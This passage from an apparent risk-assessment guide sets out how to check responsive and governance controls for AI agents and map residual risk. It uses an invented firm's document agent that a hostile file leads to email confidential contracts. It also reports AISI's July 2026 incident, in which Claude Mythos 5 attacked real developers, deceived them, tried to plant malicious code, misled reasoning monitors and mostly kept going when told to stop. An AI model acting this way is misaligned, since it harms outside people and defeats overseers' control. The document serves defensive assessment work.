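A detailed log is itself a risk. If the document agent's log kept a copy of every attachment, it would be a second, perhaps less well-guarded store of confidential papers. Keeping only the hash of each attachment avoids this and still shows whether a particular file left the firm. But a hash identifies only an exact copy, so it would not reveal that the agent had pasted one paragraph of a contract into a new document.

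Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full content of each event with its own key, so the firm can decrypt three entries for an auditor and keep the rest encrypted. This works only while the firm controls what it discloses, because the keys for each batch come from one batch key, and a court that obtained that key could read the whole batch. Zhao recommends that the second record hold only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can see it and how long the firm keeps it.

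Records also give limited evidence of intent. In State C, the log shows that someone using a particular account clicked "confirm". It doesn't show whether that person read the email, understood where it was going or clicked out of habit, and a formal grant would not show this either.

Records of an agent's actions may also leave its intent uncertain. Bindschaedler and colleagues record a model's proposed action but not its written reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and versions and some providers forbid customers to log it. If Anthropic had logged the actions of the agent that deleted other people's jobs, an investigator could have compared the deletion command with a list of the agent's own jobs. A slightly too broad command would suggest a mistake, but the investigator would still be inferring the agent's intent from its actions.

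## Checking responsive controls: stopping and undoing harm

The invented firm relies on the engineer on call to stop the document agent, since an alarm and a complete log don't stop it. The engineer can cut off the agent's access to email and ask the recipient's mail provider to remove a message. Before concluding that this response reduces risk, an assessor needs to know what harm it can still stop or undo by the time it starts. There is little published evidence on this, since corrective and recovery measures made up fewer than 4% of the safeguards in *Agents of Chaos*.

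### The order of a response

A full response has seven steps, and most of them do nothing about a document that a stranger has already read.

| Step | What the firm does | What this can achieve | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops the agent's current run | Prevents that run from doing more | Emails already delivered |
| Isolate | Cuts the agent off from email and the network | Contains any other agents or jobs it started | Copies already outside the firm |
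| Revoke credentials | Cancels the agent's passwords and access keys | Makes stolen keys useless | Anything a thief did with them earlier |
| Roll back | Restores files from a backup | Recovers altered or deleted data | Disclosure |
| Clean stored state | Removes the hostile file and anything the agent saved because of it | Stops the attack from resuming when the agent restarts | Harm before the clean-up |
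| Notify | Tells the clients whose papers leaked | Lets them limit their own losses | The leak |
| Repair the cause | Closes the route the attack used | Makes a repeat less likely | This incident |

Halting the agent comes first because it takes seconds and needs no diagnosis. Cleaning follows the rollback because the backup may contain the hostile file, which the agent would then read again. Rollback and cleaning can both destroy evidence, so the firm should copy the logs and the agent's saved files before either step. The firm can start notifying clients earlier if they still have time to protect themselves, whatever the legal deadline.

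Firms can easily overlook stored state outside their own systems. In AISI's July 2026 tests, according to its *Incident Report*, one agent left accounts and files on a public website with instructions for reusing them, and later agents reused them. Halting the first agent would not have removed the accounts or files. The security news site CyberScoop likewise describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reusing access tokens that another agent had left behind.

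A single incident can cause some harms that a firm can reverse and others that it can't. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk. A good backup would restore the records. Deleting the downloaded copy would limit the disclosure, but the users would have to trust that no other copy existed.

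### The time test

A response can prevent irreversible harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

with every time counted from the start of the harmful action. Suppose the firm begins to hold each outgoing email for ten minutes, after which the mail server sends it unless somebody has cancelled it. A hostile file gets the agent to email a client's contract to a stranger. The monitor raises an alarm at two minutes, and a reviewer decides at six minutes that the email is a leak. That leaves four minutes for the engineer to cancel it. If the review took twelve minutes, the decision would come at minute 14, when the email had already been gone for four minutes. The same alarm would be useless for stopping it.

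The late decision could still save other documents. If the agent sent another contract every ten minutes, an engineer who cut it off at minute 15 would lose one contract, compared with about 90 if nobody looked at the alarm until 15 hours later.

The deadline also depends on who receives the email. A stranger's mailbox may automatically copy every message within seconds, so asking the mail provider to remove the email will rarely help. A client who receives another client's contract by mistake may not open it for hours and may agree to delete it unread. The assessor should therefore apply the test separately to each threat.

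To estimate how many leaks the response stops, the assessor multiplies overall recall by the share of recognised leaks that people act on in time. With the second-stage check described earlier, overall recall was about 58%. Suppose the engineer meets the deadline for 90% of recognised leaks in working hours and 20% at other times, and three-quarters of the leaks happen in working hours. The engineer would then act in time on 72.5% of recognised leaks (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2). Of the 20 harmful emails a year, the firm would stop about eight (20 × 0.58 × 0.725). Even an instant response would miss eight or nine, because nobody would have recognised them as leaks.

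The firm could instead hold every flagged email until a reviewer releases it, so that a slow review would delay the email but not let a leak through. This preventive hold may be a better use of money than getting an engineer to respond faster.

### Evidence from industrial control systems

The best measurements of this problem come from a different field. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, studied the systems that run factories and water treatment plants. They call an attack "too late to recover" if, by the time the alarm sounds, the recovery procedure can no longer return the plant to safety.

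In one scenario, a water tank normally stands at level 80, the alarm sounds at 90 and the tank overflows above 100. The attacker sharply raises the inflow when the water is just below the alarm level. The controller checks the level only at intervals and the operator needs time to respond, so the water has reached 96 when recovery starts. The inlet valve takes about three seconds to close, while the water rises by about 1.5 units a second to 100.5. The tank overflows even though the alarm worked and the operator did the right thing. At that rate, recovery had to begin by 95.5 to prevent the overflow.

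In 392 of the 517 scenarios (76%) that Abbas and colleagues validated across three testbeds, it was too late to recover. The recovery procedure could not succeed in 222 of these, and carrying it out would have been dangerous in the other 170, as when venting gas from an overheated reactor risks a toxic release. When they tried two existing attack detectors, 72% of the attacks detected by one and 80% of those detected by the other were already past recovery.

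These percentages do not show how often real attacks happen too fast for a response, because the software was searching for attacks that do. Among attacks generated by two older tools, only 7% and 8% were detected too late for recovery. A document agent also has no equivalent of a tank filling at a known speed. The study shows that a detector's recall can look good while most of its alarms come too late. It also suggests testing whether an attacker could deliberately use up the time of the firm's reviewers. The assessor could plant a batch of harmless emails that trigger alarms, follow it with one realistic leak, and see whether the reviewer reaches the leak within ten minutes.

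### Harm that nobody can recall

For some harms, there is almost no time to respond. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and other people download them, the developer can't halt those copies or revoke access to them. Any protection has to be in the model before release, and even then it may not last. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for openly published protein models, but that it might not survive fine-tuning (further training by whoever holds the weights). If someone did restore the dangerous ability, the developer couldn't remove it from that person's copy.

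Leaked secrets vary more in how far the harm can be undone. The firm can cancel a leaked password, which limits the damage to whatever somebody did with it beforehand, but it cannot make leaked merger terms secret again. The assessor should therefore give the engineer's cut-off no credit for the first merger document that reaches a stranger, although it may protect the second.

Late discovery can also make a reversible harm permanent. After Anthropic found the January 2026 incident in August, it told those affected, but they had lost months in which they could have changed passwords or looked for damage. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Removing the package from the public site would prevent new installations, but the owners of those 15 systems would still have to clean them.

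### Rehearsing the response

An incident plan shows that a response exists on paper, but the assessor has to watch people carry it out to find out whether it works. Testing the rollback means deleting files from a test copy of the document store, restoring them and comparing them with the originals. A message that the backup succeeded is weaker evidence, because the backup may be incomplete or need a password that nobody can find.

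Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose rules for stopping and undoing the actions of AI agents that defend computer networks. The operator must rehearse a rollback for each reversible action and measure how long the rollback takes to restore a safe state. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to take such actions until it passes a new test. A person must also be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels. The rules are sensible, but Kang and colleagues illustrate them with invented scenarios and do not measure how well they work.

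The document agent's engineer might have one switch in the agent's control panel and another at the mail server. The assessor should test each switch with the other unavailable, and confirm that the agent can't send anything afterwards. The time to contain runs from the agent's harmful action to that confirmation. Measuring only from when the engineer opens the alarm leaves out the delay before that, which may be the longest.

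Some drills need to happen outside working hours because they reveal problems that seldom appear during the working day, such as an expired login or an engineer who lacks permission to stop the agent. The assessor could plant a marked email addressed to a mailbox the firm controls at three on a Sunday morning, without warning the engineer on call. Another member of staff should know about the drill and be able to end it.

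The results should include the share of drills that met the deadline, because the average response time can be within the deadline even when some drills miss it. In the ten-minute example, an alarm at two minutes leaves eight minutes to respond. If nine drills took three minutes after the alarm and one took 43, the average would be seven minutes, but one drill in ten would have failed. Even if 20 out of 20 drills met the deadline, the true rate of late responses could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

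*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, also recommends that organisations test their emergency shutdown procedures and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. It covers environments for testing AI agents, not ordinary business use, but a credential that expires after an hour would also limit the damage if the firm's engineer responded late.

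A response can also do harm. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, a defensive agent mistakes the bulk renaming of files during an approved migration for ransomware. It isolates the server, and customers lose their service. An engineer who has caused such an outage may take longer to act on the next alarm. The assessor should therefore record the harm a mistaken halt would cause and how quickly the firm can reverse the halt.

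### AISI's incident of July 2026

One well-documented real response followed AISI's tests in July 2026, when models acted against real targets in ten runs. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a public software project, and deceived people in the attempt. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had turned off two safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It gave the agents open internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms both changes and reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI also had no monitor built to watch these tests as they ran.

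The conduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. That response was reasonably fast, but detection had taken up to three days, so a faster halt would have made little difference.

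The halt also did not end the most serious run. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's report, that run stopped when the model used up its token allowance, while it was still pressing the project's maintainers. One maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it in a secure environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An assessor should not credit AISI's response with preventing harm that other people prevented.

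AISI had kept the transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, so investigators could replay the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) condensed the transcript up to a key moment into a summary, edited the summary and let the model continue from there. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. With 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would usually come from the user or the system's operator, and might carry more weight if it did.

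Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, or 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Replays with simulated tools may differ from the original events. Still, the results are a good reason to halt an agent by cutting off its access rather than by sending it a message to stop, which may not work.

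Before publishing its first account on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI and Anthropic published their separate analyses on 23 October. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted ones. AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review.

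AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar conduct. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them, and was resuming most of its work. OpenAI said it would review the stop conditions and internet access in outside tests of its models.

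Live monitoring should shorten the three days if the monitor isn't misled. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own earlier incidents, the ones that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Newer monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident with the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

In some runs, the instructions had wrongly ruled out the intended solution, and AISI now checks that each task has a permitted one. That check does not fix the whole problem, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI (2026) therefore holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. In its August account, AISI also traces the incident to its earlier judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk. It made that judgement with earlier models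 and did not revisit it quickly enough as models became more capable.

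## Checking governance controls: who decides, who accepts the risk, who verifies

Governance controls reduce risk indirectly, by getting people to build, test and repair other controls. For example, a rule requiring a fresh decision on internet access for each new model might have helped AISI, but only if it had led someone to restrict the access or monitor the tests.

An assessor therefore shouldn't count governance as a separate barrier. Suppose the invented firm reviews its list of approved domains and removes some forgotten exceptions, cutting harmful emails from 20 a year to 15. Retesting the domain block would already capture that improvement. If the assessor also entered the review in the residual-risk formula with an effectiveness of 0.25, the estimate would drop to about 11, although the firm would still send 15 harmful emails a year.

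Evidence about governance is more useful for judging how long other evidence stays valid. A test of the block in January applies to the list as it was then. If anyone can add a domain without approval, the result may be worthless by June, but the assessor has reason to rely on it for longer if an owner approves every change.

### What to ask for

A governance policy is easy to write, so the assessor should look for decisions that people took under it.

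| Item | Evidence to ask for | A failure at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each control | A name, and a recent decision by that person | The mail monitor belongs to "IT" and nobody adjusts it |
| Threshold set in advance | A dated limit, older than the test results | The limit rises after a bad result |
| Person entitled to accept the risk | The delegation of authority, and a signed decision with an expiry date | A project manager accepts a risk to the whole firm |
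| Triggers for reassessment | A list of events, and a case where one led to a new assessment | The supplier changes the model and the old results stay in force |
| Authority to stop | Standing permission, and a drill in which someone used it | The engineer has to wake the head of operations first |
| Internal challenge | A recorded objection and the response to it | Everyone who reviews the agent works for its owner |
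| Outside review | The reviewer's contract, access and full findings | The firm decides what the reviewer may see and publish |

Dates matter most for the threshold, because someone could change it after seeing the results. Suppose that in January the head of operations set a limit of ten leaked documents a year. With the ten-minute hold on outgoing mail, the firm would stop about eight of the 20 harmful emails, so about 12 would get through. Raising the limit to 15 after seeing this estimate would turn a failure into a pass without protecting any more documents. There can be good reasons to change a limit, but the assessor should then report the result against both the old and new limits.

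Something similar may have happened at xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that the company's draft safety policy had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds. The final policy, published in August, omitted them. This does not establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but outsiders could no longer hold the company to them.

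The person who accepts the risk needs authority that matches the possible loss. The head of operations might reasonably accept an occasional leaked price list, but if a leak of merger terms could ruin the firm, the board should decide. The head of operations also benefits from the agent's work, while the clients bear much of the harm. Somebody who does not answer to the head of operations, perhaps the firm's lawyer, should therefore be able to take objections to the board.

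The engineer on call needs the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone. If the alarm comes two minutes into the ten-minute hold and the head of operations takes nine minutes to answer the phone, the email goes out before the engineer can get approval to stop it. Restarting the agent is less urgent and can wait for the owner's approval.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audit conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change daily. The firm should reopen its risk decision after a model update, a new tool or a confirmed leak, or on the decision's expiry date if none of these happens first.

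### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues looked for many of these items in the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul the twelve had promised to publish one. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

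Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision found anywhere for each criterion would score 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall does not depend on new research. On governance alone, that company would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

| Governance item | Scores across the twelve frameworks |
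|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | Ten score 50% or more |
| Named risk owners | Microsoft 75%; nine score 25% or less |
| Management risk committee | G42 90%; median 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; median 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; seven score 0% |
| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90%; nine score 10% or less |

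Most of the companies do a much better job of explaining how they decide whether to release a model than of explaining who checks the decision. Even at companies that scored better, the checks have limits. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and the risk left after safeguards, but the company's leaders can decide without it, although the board can reverse their decision. Anthropic's outside reviewers checked whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

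Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on what Stelling and colleagues call assurance processes. These are ways of producing positive evidence that a model is safe when security and misuse safeguards may not be enough, chiefly because the model itself might act against its developers. The median score was 6% and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30%. OpenAI listed properties that such evidence should establish, for example that a model cannot carry out certain tasks on its own, but it gave no measurable threshold for them, and without one nobody can later prove that a company missed its target. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical limits on misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

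The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising a lot. The scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They disclose this connection and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the scoring.

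Anthropic's 34% score is also out of date. It applies to version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026. Under version 2.2, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions, staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company committed to pausing training if it could not meet its safety requirements. The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. An assessor should check the current policy for each of these provisions instead of reusing the old score.

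### Who sets the limit under current rules

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework, which must also cover the models they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them vaguely.

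*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report concludes that verification is still incomplete in California because the state needs stronger evaluators and enough information about serious incidents.

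The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets companies decide first which risks are acceptable. Signatories write the criteria for accepting a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. They must apply these criteria, with the safety margin described earlier, before going ahead, and give their framework to the EU's AI Office. An assessor can therefore check whether a company followed its criteria, but must separately judge whether they were strict enough.

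Britain has no law of this kind. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) argues that government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. The committee lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal use, and powers to halt a deployment. AISI relies on companies' cooperation to test models and cannot compel them to act when its findings differ from theirs. The government may or may not adopt the committee's conclusions.

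### Controls with nobody named

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined who is supposed to do what at a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They modelled the company's safeguards from published frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws, then applied a safety-engineering method that checks whether each control has someone to operate it, an action that person may take and feedback on the result.

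The model had 21 rows, and the analysis produced about 50 points on which the published descriptions were incomplete or needed to be consistent. Access controls, sandboxes, monitoring and code review were fairly well described. Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
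- reporting incidents.

Carlucci and colleagues do not conclude that nobody does these jobs. A company may have an owner it has not named publicly. The gap is still a reason to ask who is responsible, particularly for the risk assessments and summaries, because they correspond to duties under SB 53.

The study also found a named authority for expanding a deployment but none for reducing it. Such an organisation will tend to approve expansions, because someone is responsible for handling requests to expand but no one is responsible for handling concerns about earlier expansions. The documents also describe the software that enforces access rules and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules. The document agent has the same potential weakness, since its mail tool may enforce the approved list perfectly while the list gets longer every week.

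Carlucci and colleagues used a second method to trace how controls can weaken when nothing breaks. At the firm, staff might add exceptions to the list to save time, and the security team might delete monitoring rules that had never caught anything. The agent's email might also double while the number of reviewers stayed the same. The extra email alone would raise the alarms from about 20 a week to about 40. Each change looks reasonable, but they all loosen control at once, so the same bad email becomes more likely to pass every check. A model update can weaken the controls overnight if the firm calibrated its monitor on the old model.

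Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents and did not observe any company, so these are possibilities to investigate. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and other analysts might have drawn the structure differently. Their proposed measurements are still practical. An assessor can ask the firm for the number and age of its exceptions, the time from each alert to an intervention, and each reviewer's workload, and check whether these worsen from quarter to quarter.

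### Four levels of assurance

An outside reviewer's conclusion depends on what the reviewer could see and had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies:

| Level | Access | What the auditors assume | What they can detect | What they cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any intentional concealment |
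| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Negligence, cherry-picked results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
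| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, any process and internal messages about safety, over several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, major secret training runs, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves collusion, tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks, and well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in that cryptography |

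A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, but it does not mean the company is safer. In auditors' terms, it lowers audit risk, not residual risk. An AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at least about $1 million, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

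The difference between the two lower levels matters for most claims about governance. An auditor at AAL-1 can read that a company has a release procedure, while one at AAL-2 can check the decision records and ask staff whether they followed it for a particular model. Similarly, at the invented firm, an interview with the head of operations shows what that person believes about approvals, but an auditor can use the mail server's records to check which emails were sent.

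Timing also limits what an audit can find. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. The incidents of July 2026 support this approach, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests, and a review just before public release would have come too late.

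### How independent the evaluators are

Demand for outside review is growing quickly. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but the people who would carry them out depend on AI companies for access, and often for money.

Brundage and colleagues would ban payment that depends on an audit's result, but they note that an auditor may still go easy on a client to win the next contract. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay within 10%, an auditor would need at least ten clients, and there are few frontier AI companies. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. The paper recommends that lead auditors hold no such shares directly, that others disclose theirs, and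 that the field urgently look for ways to fund auditors that don't rely on the companies they audit. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, though this doesn't weaken the argument about incentives.

Control over publication can matter as much as money. All twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outsiders report their findings without interference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes terms that appear to be OpenAI's for GPT-5. Evaluators could publish freely about their independent tests of the released model, but they needed the company's approval to publish work done before release under a confidentiality agreement. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, and METR did publish a full report, but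 readers cannot tell whether published reports are typical if a company can veto publication.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list.

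OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It is also giving the assessors some internal models and information about training, which most earlier evaluators lacked. On the scale above, the missing messages would rule out AAL-3, which nobody has achieved. The restricted interviews are a more immediate problem because AAL-2 requires interviews across several departments, and an employee may be less frank when the company knows about the conversation.

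The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", with the developer choosing their timing and depth. The companies prefer to keep this flexibility. It is sensible for getting useful test results, but a company could also use it to avoid an unwelcome question. An assessor should therefore ask who chose the questions and what access the company refused.

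Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. Such ties could make an evaluator too ready to see danger, just as fees could make one too ready to overlook it. Disclosure helps with both problems, and so does publishing methods that a rival evaluator can repeat. But even a perfectly independent evaluator has limited tools. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

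### When companies switch safeguards off

Governance also covers who may turn a control off. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, warns in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally without key safeguards. He thinks this may have contributed to recent incidents but does not point to a specific case.

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have confirmed part of this. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledged that its models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions when they attacked three organisations. These admissions concern tests, so they don't show how often safeguards are off in everyday internal work. Both companies have extended their internal monitoring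 since the summer.

Evaluators can have good reasons to switch off a safeguard, as AISI did to measure the most its test models could do. But this removes a control that the residual-risk estimate may have counted, so another control has to replace it. At OpenAI, monitoring might have served as that replacement, but it failed to flag what the agents were doing.

In each such case, an assessor should ask for the written exception, which should include the approver's name, the safeguard removed, the substitute and the exception's end date. If the invented firm suspended its domain block for a week to move to a new mail server, the exception should also record who watched the outgoing mail that week. If there was no substitute, the assessor should give the block no credit for those seven days.

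## Mapping residual risk, threat by threat

A residual-risk map is a table that lists the controls for each threat, their assurance types, the evidence for them and the risk that remains. Each threat has its own row because a control can work well against one threat and do nothing about another. For example, the domain block counts as a control against emails to unlisted domains, but not against emails that reach the wrong client.

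### Filling in the map

An assessor can build the map in six steps:

1. Fix the harm, list the routes by which it could happen, and give each route a row.
2. List only the controls that act on that route, with the assurance type of each.
3. Record the evidence for each control, including who tested it, on which version, how many times and with what result.
4. Write down what has to be true for that evidence to apply in real use.
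5. Describe what remains in words, and add a number if the evidence supports one.
6. Name the person who answers for the row, and set a review date.

In early December 2026, three rows for the document agent might look like this:

| Threat | Controls | Assurance type | Evidence | Assumptions | What remains | Owner | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile file gets the agent to email a confidential document to an outsider | Domain block; mail monitor; ten-minute hold and cut-off; log, compared weekly with the mail gateway | Preventive; detective; responsive; evidentiary | 10 of 200 test files got through; monitor flagged 80 of 100 planted emails; staff stopped 15 of 20 flagged emails in drills; comparison found 30 of 40 planted emails | 400 hostile files a year; real attacks resemble the tests | About 8 leaks a year, 1 of them unknown to the firm | Head of operations |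 1 March 2027, or the next model update |
| The agent pastes confidential text into the body of an email | Domain block; mail monitor | Preventive; detective | Block refused every unlisted address in direct calls; monitor not evaluated on pasted text | Every email goes through the mail tool | Leaks to listed addresses, number unknown | Head of security | 15 January 2027 |
| A hostile CV or tender makes the agent write a false summary | No effective control | None | Not evaluated | None | The whole inherent risk, size unknown | Nobody yet | 15 December 2026 |

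"No effective control" means the assessor looked for a control on this route and found none that works. "Not evaluated" means nobody has run a test, so the assessor gives the control no credit. A blank cell could mean either of these, or that a test found no problem.

The third row is easy to leave out because the firm has no safeguard to list there. But a false summary could lead the firm to interview an unsuitable candidate instead of a better one. Some employees probably also read the original CV, but the firm doesn't require it, and the assessor has no evidence of how often they do.

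Evidence columns often mix measurements with targets and estimates. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a book that proposes a design for corporate systems run partly by AI agents, avoids this by labelling its important figures as guaranteed by design, argued, targeted or measured. None is labelled as measured. One target is to avoid more than 85% of incidents before they happen, which a reader could easily mistake for a result if it had no label. In the document agent's first row, the 80 flagged emails are a measurement, but the 400 hostile files a year are an estimate. If the true number of hostile files were 800, the leaks would double.

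### Calculating the leaks

Of the 400 hostile files in the first row, 5% get past the model's training and the domain block, usually because the attacker can read mail at a listed domain. That makes 20 emails a year. The monitor flags 80% of them in time, and staff recognise and cancel 75% of the flagged ones before the ten-minute hold ends:

leaks = 400 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 8

| What happens to the 20 emails | Number | Does the document leak? |
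|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the email and staff stop it | 12 | No |
| The monitor flags the email but staff do not stop it | 4 | Yes |
| The monitor never flags the email | 4 | Yes |

The firm previously estimated 12 leaks. It has since dropped the second-stage check, which was discarding some true alarms, and put another engineer on call at night. Reviewers now have to read all of the roughly 1,000 alarms a year.

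Eight leaks is only just within the limit of ten that the head of operations set in January. Even if every rate in the calculation is right, chance alone would take the total above ten in about 18% of years. The rates are also uncertain. Ten successes in 200 tests are consistent with a true rate from about 2.4% to 9%, which would mean about 4 to 14 leaks.

The firm knows about the four leaks that the monitor flagged, but not about the other four. Each week, a program compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's deliveries and checks each recipient against project records. Staff complete these records at the end of the week, so the firm can't run this check before an email leaves. If the program finds three of the four unflagged leaks, there are still eight leaks, but the firm knows about seven and can warn the clients affected.

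The comparison also helps the firm estimate the total number of leaks, including those nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The monitor flagged four leaks, and the comparison might find six, including three of those four. The monitor would then have flagged half of the leaks the comparison found, and so probably about half of all leaks, which puts the total at about eight. An estimate from such small counts is rough, and it will be too low if the monitor and the comparison tend to miss the same emails.

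### Controls that miss the same attacks

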